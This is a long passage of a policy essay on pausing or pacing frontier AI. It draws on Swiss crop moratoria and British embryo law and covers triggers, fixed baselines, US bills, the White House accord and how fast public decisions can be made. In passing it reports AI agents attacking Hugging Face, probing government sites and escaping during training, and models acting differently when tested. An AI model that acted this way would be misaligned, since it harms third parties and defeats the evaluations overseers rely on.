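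Newer techniques have increased the drawbacks of waiting. The moratorium that Swiss voters approved for an earlier generation of technology now also has to cover gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Chandrasekhar and Hunt (2024) reported in *CRISPR* that Switzerland might exempt gene editing. The European Parliament has backed treating some gene-edited plants like conventionally bred ones, and Schuller reports in *Gentech* that both supporters and opponents in Switzerland are calling for action.

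### Calls for a pause in AI

The first prominent call to pause AI came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but the laboratories did not pause the training.

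Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He says researchers can learn far more from today's models.

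Applied to the example above, Amodei's argument is that the world would have waited and learned nothing. That is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but less so to a pause for government. Legislators could have spent six months setting up a regulator without needing a more dangerous model to do it.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gave the public a role that the 2023 letter had not. But the statement did not define public buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could each give a different result. Poll results on a ban also vary widely depending on the alternative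 respondents are offered.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a more limited request than the call for a slowdown that observers often describe. The signatories want the option to buy time, for reasons similar to Arrow and Fisher's, but they say that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to do so.

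Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

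Amodei says that under "pacing", training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and evaluators would confirm it. He adds that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation, though none of his three steps gives the public a decision to make.

His rivals answered within hours. According to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had disagreed two days earlier.

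Agreeing in principle was easier than putting the agreement into practice. Later in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described Altman explaining to his employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

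A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set clear safety rules and processes. As Common Dreams describes it, this pause would give the government time to build an institution. The pause could succeed even if scientists learned nothing new, because the United States would then have a public body able to block the next model. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is different because its supporters have already decided that superintelligence should not be built.

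These proposals differ a good deal in how the halt would end.

| Proposal or pause | When work could resume | Who would judge that |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | After at least six months, with shared safety rules | Not specified |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | After scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, the pause on advanced AI | Once a new regulator has set its rules | Congress and the regulator |
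| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Once the company is confident of its added safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | January at the earliest, if the company is satisfied | Anthropic |

### Two companies that stopped by themselves

OpenAI's pause in September was its second in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the second hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

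Both halts followed an accident, so OpenAI had specific failures to study. But people outside the company could neither predict the halts nor verify them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

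Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not follow an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks and could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

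The company is using the time partly to make its models harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

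Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do the company much damage, although they might react differently to a year-long halt.

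The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Even so, each day gained would require Anthropic to delay training by roughly two or three weeks. The effect is small because the delay affects one stage of one model, while research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep using existing models to find better methods, then apply them when training begins in January.

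Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this to achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait recurs with every such model and delays the use of each one to build the next. The table gives the median delays he reports, including those for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

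| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland favours a much longer halt. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei himself had written in September that an extra year or two could do good, and neither wait would delay superintelligence by nearly that long.

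Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughable. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. If six more generations of Claude are enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities, as he supposes, waits of 14 days each would total at most 84 days.

The critics are probably right about how short the delay will be, but delay is only one measure of a pause. If Anthropic makes its models harder to steal, the six weeks may have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The pause does much less for democratic choice, because no legislature, court or assembly has a decision to make before training starts in January, and the company will judge its own progress.

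Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. That is some reassurance, but it depends on someone being willing to risk their job.

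### Why one firm's pause is different

A company that pauses alone can delay a new capability only by the length of its lead over its closest rival. If the leading company halts for six weeks and its closest rival is two weeks behind, the rival reaches the same point after two weeks, so society gains only two weeks. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for a year would usually give society a few months at most.

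A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals also has a reason not to stop. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a developer that believes things have an 80% chance of going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. That developer would think that stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Every developer can reason this way about the others, even though they can't all be the most careful.

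Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the companies to hunters after a stag. The hunters can catch it only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. The invented payoffs below show what one company gets from each combination of choices.

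| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. It should slow down if p is more than one half. This becomes harder with more companies, so two might trust each other enough to slow down when six would not. If each of five rivals is 80% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

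Companies that all want a slower pace may still race, and reliable checks on what the others are doing could be enough to prevent this. Landemore and Tang say that evaluators working inside the companies are a start, but that they cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and they judge by the companies' own thresholds.

Their comparison fails if a company would most like to race while the others wait. If the 2 in the table were a 4, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust would no longer help and somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Which version is right depends mainly on how dangerous the companies think a race is. A company that expects the winner to share in a catastrophe will value a joint slowdown highly, while one that thinks the fears are exaggerated will see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead.

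Competition law also restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of co-ordination are legally difficult and need government support. Fudan University describes one proposal for a collective pause, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The biologists of 1974 co-ordinated their pause with a letter, but they were not competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

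### The case against pausing

The people who lose most from a delay may be those who would have benefited first. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. For a patient who dies during the delay, waiting is as irreversible as any deployment. In the example at the start, the first year's benefit is 10. If it were more than 60, deploying at once would be the better choice, even though the country would learn the outcome by waiting.

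This is a serious objection to a long halt on all AI, but it is weaker against a halt on training more powerful models, because doctors and scientists could keep using the ones they have. Society would then lose only the extra good that the next model would have done during the delay, though that may still be a lot if progress is as fast as Amodei believes.

Politicians' most common objection to a pause is that rivals, above all China, would overtake the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives this as one reason he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate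 an international deal, then resume slowly if the talks failed.

An agreement among the leading AI companies to slow down together could also protect them from challengers. OpenAI says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. With less competition, the public could end up with AI that develops more slowly and is controlled by fewer companies.

Finally, a temporary halt may never end. Switzerland's five-year moratorium will have lasted 25 years when the current extension expires, although the research it was meant to allow time for was published in 2012. Each renewal was easy because the farmers who benefit from the ban are organised, while the people who might have gained from crops that nobody developed do not know it. The superintelligence statement of 2025 could also lead to an indefinite halt, since a small group of dissenting scientists might be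 enough to deny that a consensus exists.

Its supporters can answer that a permanent ban is the right result if nobody ever finds a safe way to build superintelligence. The Swiss case isn't plainly a failure either, because elected politicians voted on every extension and the country gave up little. The 1925 halt on leaded petrol, by comparison, ended too soon.

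## Can a decision point be built into a gradual process?

A legislature can build a decision into a gradual process by forbidding a particular step in advance and naming a body that may permit it. Britain has governed research on human embryos this way since 1990. The method could work for AI too, but it is much harder to say where one step ends and the next begins.

### Britain's fourteen-day limit

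Louise Brown's birth in England in July 1978 showed that doctors could fertilise a human egg outside the body and produce a healthy baby. The technique also left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. In 1982 the government asked a sixteen-member committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow.

Warnock's 1984 report recommended permitting research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority. Shortly after day 14, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of the body's layout. But development is continuous, and an embryo on day 15 differs little from one on day 14. Warnock argued that the law needed a definite limit to reassure the public, and that anyone could count days. Her argument is close to Quinn's advice to the self-torturer to fix a stopping point in advance.

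Parliament took six years to agree. Three members of the committee had opposed all research on embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped it, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow regulated research rather than ban it.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A new body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licenses individual clinics and projects, and neither its chair nor its deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Larger steps need a more public decision. For some new kinds of work, ministers must first put regulations to a vote in both houses of parliament, and only a new act can change the 14-day limit on keeping embryos.

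### The vote on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause fatal disease. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. A daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

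British law did not let clinics use eggs or embryos altered in this way. In 2008 parliament kept the prohibition but allowed for a later exception to prevent mitochondrial disease. Scientists continued the laboratory work under licence. From 2011 an expert panel reviewed the evidence three times for the HFEA, which also consulted the public through a survey, workshops and open meetings. In 2014 the government consulted on draft regulations. Most of those who replied were opposed, but they had chosen to take part and so did not necessarily represent the country.

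On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved regulations allowing mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed three weeks later. Clinics still needed a licence from the fertility regulator, the HFEA, which first ordered another scientific review. It issued the first licence in March 2017, and it must also approve each patient's treatment separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure.

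At every stage, the technique stayed illegal until someone with the authority to do so permitted it, and delay by the public bodies never counted as consent. That delay hurt families at risk of having a sick child. But the process did not lead to a permanent ban, and it ended in a vote by politicians whom the public could remove.

The law's weak point was that it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by cloning, because cloning involves no fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later overturned the ruling. A law that defines AI models by how they are built could fail in the same way, because developers can change their methods far more easily than biologists can find another way to make an embryo.

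### Five places to put a trigger

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that forces a review or a halt. In embryo research, the trigger is the embryo's age in days. For AI, a legislature could base the trigger on the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, the use of AI to build AI, the model's release, or its entry into a particular sector.

A developer can estimate **training compute**, the number of operations used to train a model, before training begins. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose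 model poses systemic risk. Large data centres are hard to hide, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests combining approvals based on compute with reports on how data centres are used, which a regulator could check. But a developer can make a model more capable without exceeding the limit by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model use more computing power on each question after training. A fixed limit also lets through more capable models every year as methods improve.

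**Measured capability.** Capability tests come closer to measuring what the public cares about, such as whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers. But developers can train models to do well or badly on a test they know, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Secret tests are harder to game. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 told three federal agencies to build a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Secrecy also makes these decisions harder to scrutinize. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that developers have little chance to challenge a decision that their model is covered. The public would find it even harder to judge whether the threshold was in the right place.

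**The use of AI to build AI.** A regulator could base a trigger on the number of days between the end of a model's training and its first use in research, or on the share of a laboratory's computing power that AI agents control. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American think tank IFP, finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation of AI research but says that the resulting acceleration is less well understood. This trigger could therefore come early enough to matter, though nobody knows where to set it. It is also easy to evade, because staff can approve an agent's proposals without reading them or give the work to last month's model. Outsiders cannot see either of these happening inside the company.

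**Release.** A public launch is the simplest trigger to enforce because everyone can see it. A developer can avoid it by using the model only internally, calling a limited launch a preview, or changing an existing product a little at a time. The trigger also comes too late for some dangers, such as the OpenAI agent that escaped during training in September.

**Entry into a sector.** A public body can require approval before anyone uses AI to choose patients' treatment or mark exams, as the Irish citizens' jury wanted for healthcare. Schools and hospitals already answer to regulators who know the work. But a company can avoid approval by selling a medical chatbot as a "wellness" product, and a doctor can enter a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot that nobody approved for medicine. Developers also remain free to make more capable models, so this trigger allows a choice about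 how AI arrives but not whether it does.

### Measuring from a fixed baseline

Even with a perfect test, a large gain can build up without approval if the law compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a rule requires approval for any model that scores at least 10 points higher than its predecessor, and a developer makes five releases that each gain 8 points. None of the releases needs approval, though together they gain 40 points.

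The alternative is a fixed baseline, set at the last level a public body authorised. The table shows the case where the regulator approves each model it reviews and that model's score becomes the new baseline.

| Release | Total gain | Gain over previous release | Gain over last authorised level | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 8 | No |
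| 4 | 32 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 8 | No |

The second and fourth releases now need approval. If the regulator refuses the second, the baseline stays at zero and the developer cannot go beyond 9 points, however many versions it makes. Under the first rule, the unreviewed gain can grow without limit, by almost 10 points per release.

American law on medical devices has a weakness of the first kind. Most new devices that need clearance get it by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. In 2010 DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant that had reached American patients through a long chain of such comparisons, without a clinical trial.

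Some AI companies have used something closer to a fixed baseline. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy compared each new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, rather than the last one released. It also required a new assessment once six months of improvements had built up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines pacing by when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability, so splitting progress into smaller releases would make no difference.

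A fixed baseline works only if scores mean the same thing from year to year. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer measure improvement, and the regulator has to link its scores to those of a harder test. An average can also hide a large change. A model that gains 40 points in biology and nothing in four other subjects has gained only 8 on average, so dangerous abilities need separate baselines.

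### Who can say no to an AI model now?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. The table lists them alongside existing arrangements and the principles Amodei proposed in November.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If nobody objects | The public's part | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The developer | Release goes ahead | Can read what the company publishes | In use, and the company can change them |
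| White House accord | The developer, with outside auditors and a board committee | Release goes ahead | None | Signed 29 September, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Release goes ahead | Through elected lawmakers | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly the provider, under official supervision | Use goes ahead if the provider meets its duties | Through elected lawmakers | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
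| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new federal regulator | Release stays forbidden | Through Congress | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators and the commerce secretary | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards | Through Congress | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent verifiers test, and the government can block | Release goes ahead | Through Congress | Proposed |
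| Amodei's five principles | Not fully settled | Depends on the law | Through Congress | Proposal, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |

Only the MONITOR Act has the same default as British embryo law, because it would make approval a condition of release. It was introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI draft would require a model to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could still block it. FRONTIER includes no binding federal safety standards.

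The default matters most when a regulator is short of time or staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal agency must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block the release. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. A government could weaken such a check by understaffing the agency, without repealing anything. Under a rule like the HFEA's, understaffing would slow the developers instead.

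None of the American bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it would take effect 18 months later, but the power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately.

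States have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws keep the public better informed but do not make developers wait for permission. All three federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

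### The accord and the unofficial licence

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

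The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board, but the board decides what to do. Two weeks before the signing, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a group of civil society organisations had asked the Senate for binding government standards and for independent auditors to examine every advanced model.

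The federal government has already shown that it can end public access to a model without any of these bills. Under Trump's June order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. The legal publisher Mondaq notes that the order includes an express statement that it creates no licensing requirement, though companies may find it risky not to take part. That month the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the resulting licensing system voluntary "in name only".

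The company obeyed when it was told no, so this looks like a decision point, but the think tank says the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*). Voters chose the president, but they cannot judge his decisions about AI models if they don't know the criteria or, in some cases, that he made a decision. The MONITOR Act would put a similar power into law, where Congress could set its limits and courts could review its use.

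### Europe's postponed duties

The EU has the most developed law, but it has delayed its main check on particular uses. The AI Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who can get a loan. Providers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a month earlier an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

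Companies had complained that the technical standards were not ready, and a duty that nobody knows how to meet may do little good. But adoption continued during the sixteen months while officials finished the standards. Many systems on the market before the new date will also be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier that improves its product in small steps may be able to argue for years that no single change was significant. The rule that compares each model with its predecessor has the same weakness. If the law had kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready, delay would have hurt suppliers and given them a strong reason to help finish the standards.

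### Evaluators inside the company, and speed limits

Amodei wants legislation to include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had compared frontier models to airliners and called for the government to block or reverse their release if they failed safety tests.

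Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They could watch for triggers that the company can otherwise hide, such as internal use of a model or the automation of research. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require "truly independent monitors" at every company, and the SAFE AI draft would make them government staff. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who may report only to its board, provides information but no power to refuse.

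Under Amodei's speed limit, a new model can't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. This requires no test of capability, and dividing progress into smaller models would only add more waits. But each wait ends automatically, and nobody has to approve what follows. The SAFE AI draft goes further by letting the federal AI centre require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If the limit were 20 points a year, the developer in the earlier example could make two of its five releases in the first year but would have to hold back the third.

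Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its chief executive's essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In his November essay, Amodei takes a stronger position on at least one point, writing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz supports this position.

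OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also says that choices about the pace of AI "should be made through democratic processes". But as Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills, an agency or the commerce secretary would make the main decisions about particular models. None of the bills would require a vote like the one in 2015, when British ministers had to return to parliament before the regulator could permit a new kind of step.

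### Making permission run out

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a second decision, which is useful when the first was based on poor information. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an early draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Congress would then have had to decide whether to continue the override, with three more years of evidence.

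An expiry date has different effects on restrictions and permissions. When a restriction expires, the activity becomes legal again. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and they returned to the shops in 2004 because Congress did not renew the ban. The activity has to stop if a permission expires. The HFEA's research licences last at most three years, so a laboratory has to justify its work again to continue.

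An AI law could combine the two ideas. Suppose a parliament lets schools use an AI tutor for three years, after which they must stop unless parliament votes to renew. The tutor's supporters would have to show that it had worked. That is easier to demand than asking its critics to organise a repeal. But if schools had meanwhile dismissed their human tutors, members of parliament would be choosing between the AI tutor and no tutor at all. The law would therefore have to require some schools to keep teaching without the AI tutor, to preserve the alternative and give parliament a comparison.

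Renewal can also become routine, as it did with Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops. If every minor permission had its own expiry date, legislators would soon renew most of them without reading them. Sunset clauses therefore suit the few permissions that would be hardest to withdraw later.

### Do approval rules protect the companies already in front?

Approval costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and half of revenue for one earning $40 million. The large company may welcome a rule that keeps the small one out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei wants to slow this competition while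 his company is currently winning it.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor, had duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An exemption would help a start-up that builds an app, but a start-up trying to overtake Anthropic would bear the full cost of approval just as it became a serious rival. Requiring approval would therefore probably reduce competition at the frontier, though a government could limit the loss by paying for the tests itself.

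Early rules may also preserve early mistakes. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic preferred transparency rules to binding ones because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the main danger. This is Collingridge's dilemma, which he mentions by name. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. For the period before risks are clear, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests avoiding overregulation while building up the government's ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

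Another reply, suggested by British embryo law, is to keep the same rule about who must give permission but make the conditions easier to change. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of embryo research in 2001 and allowed mitochondrial donation in 2015, but kept the licence requirement throughout. A frontier AI law could similarly let a regulator replace an outdated test but require the legislature to vote on any increase in the overall limit.

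The 14-day limit has been slower to change. For a quarter of a century it barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days and stopped. In 2024 the HFEA proposed doubling the limit to 28 days, but it cannot make the change itself, so researchers who think the extra two weeks would help explain miscarriages have to persuade parliament.

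## Can public decisions keep up with AI?

Britain could take twelve years over its law on embryo research because scientists were still far from being able to reach the 14-day limit. A public body deciding about frontier AI will usually have much less time. Whether it can act soon enough depends on its latency, the time from the first sign that a decision is needed to when the decision takes effect.

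### How long does a public decision take?

Latency has five parts. Someone in authority notices the sign, a government convenes people to consider it, those people deliberate, a body with legal power authorises a decision, and officials enforce it.

Suppose a government sets up a new citizens' assembly on some AI capability and then legislates. If noticing takes 1 month, convening 3, deliberating 4, authorising 12 and enforcing 6, the latency is 26 months. A standing body with powers granted in advance skips convening and authorising. If it needs a month for each of the other steps, its latency is 3 months.

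Both cases are invented, but the first is close to what happened with abortion in Ireland. Parliament voted to set up the assembly in July 2016, and the members first met in October. They voted on abortion in April 2017, the referendum took place in May 2018, and legal abortion services began in January 2019. The table compares this timeline with others, in months.

| Mechanism | Noticing | Convening | Deliberating | Authorising | Enforcing | Total |
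|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assembly, then a law (invented) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 26 |
| Standing body with powers (invented) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Irish assembly and referendum on abortion | Not counted | 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| British embryo committee and law | 48, with convening | – | 24 | 76 | 9 | 157 |
| Cambridge's review board, from the start of the halt | Not counted | 6, with deliberating | – | 1 | 0 | 7 |

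The time needed for authorising varies the most. The British parliament spent more than six years on embryo research but banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of a court ruling, because its members already agreed about cloning. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, so twelve months may be optimistic for the United States. Convening can also be slow, as Ireland's long wait for an assembly on AI shows.

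Cambridge could better afford its seven months, because the experiments were on hold in the meantime.

### How far does AI move in that time?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, no model from the biggest laboratories scored even 1%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. By early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

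Those last two scores come from a setup that is adapted to OpenAI's models and preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves. On the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it saves, the scores were 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Even there, scores rose from almost nothing to 70% in eight months, which is less than a third of the new assembly's latency.

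Prices are falling quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is a rough guide, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 when someone first notices the problem costs about $530 after 3 months and about $4 after 26 months.

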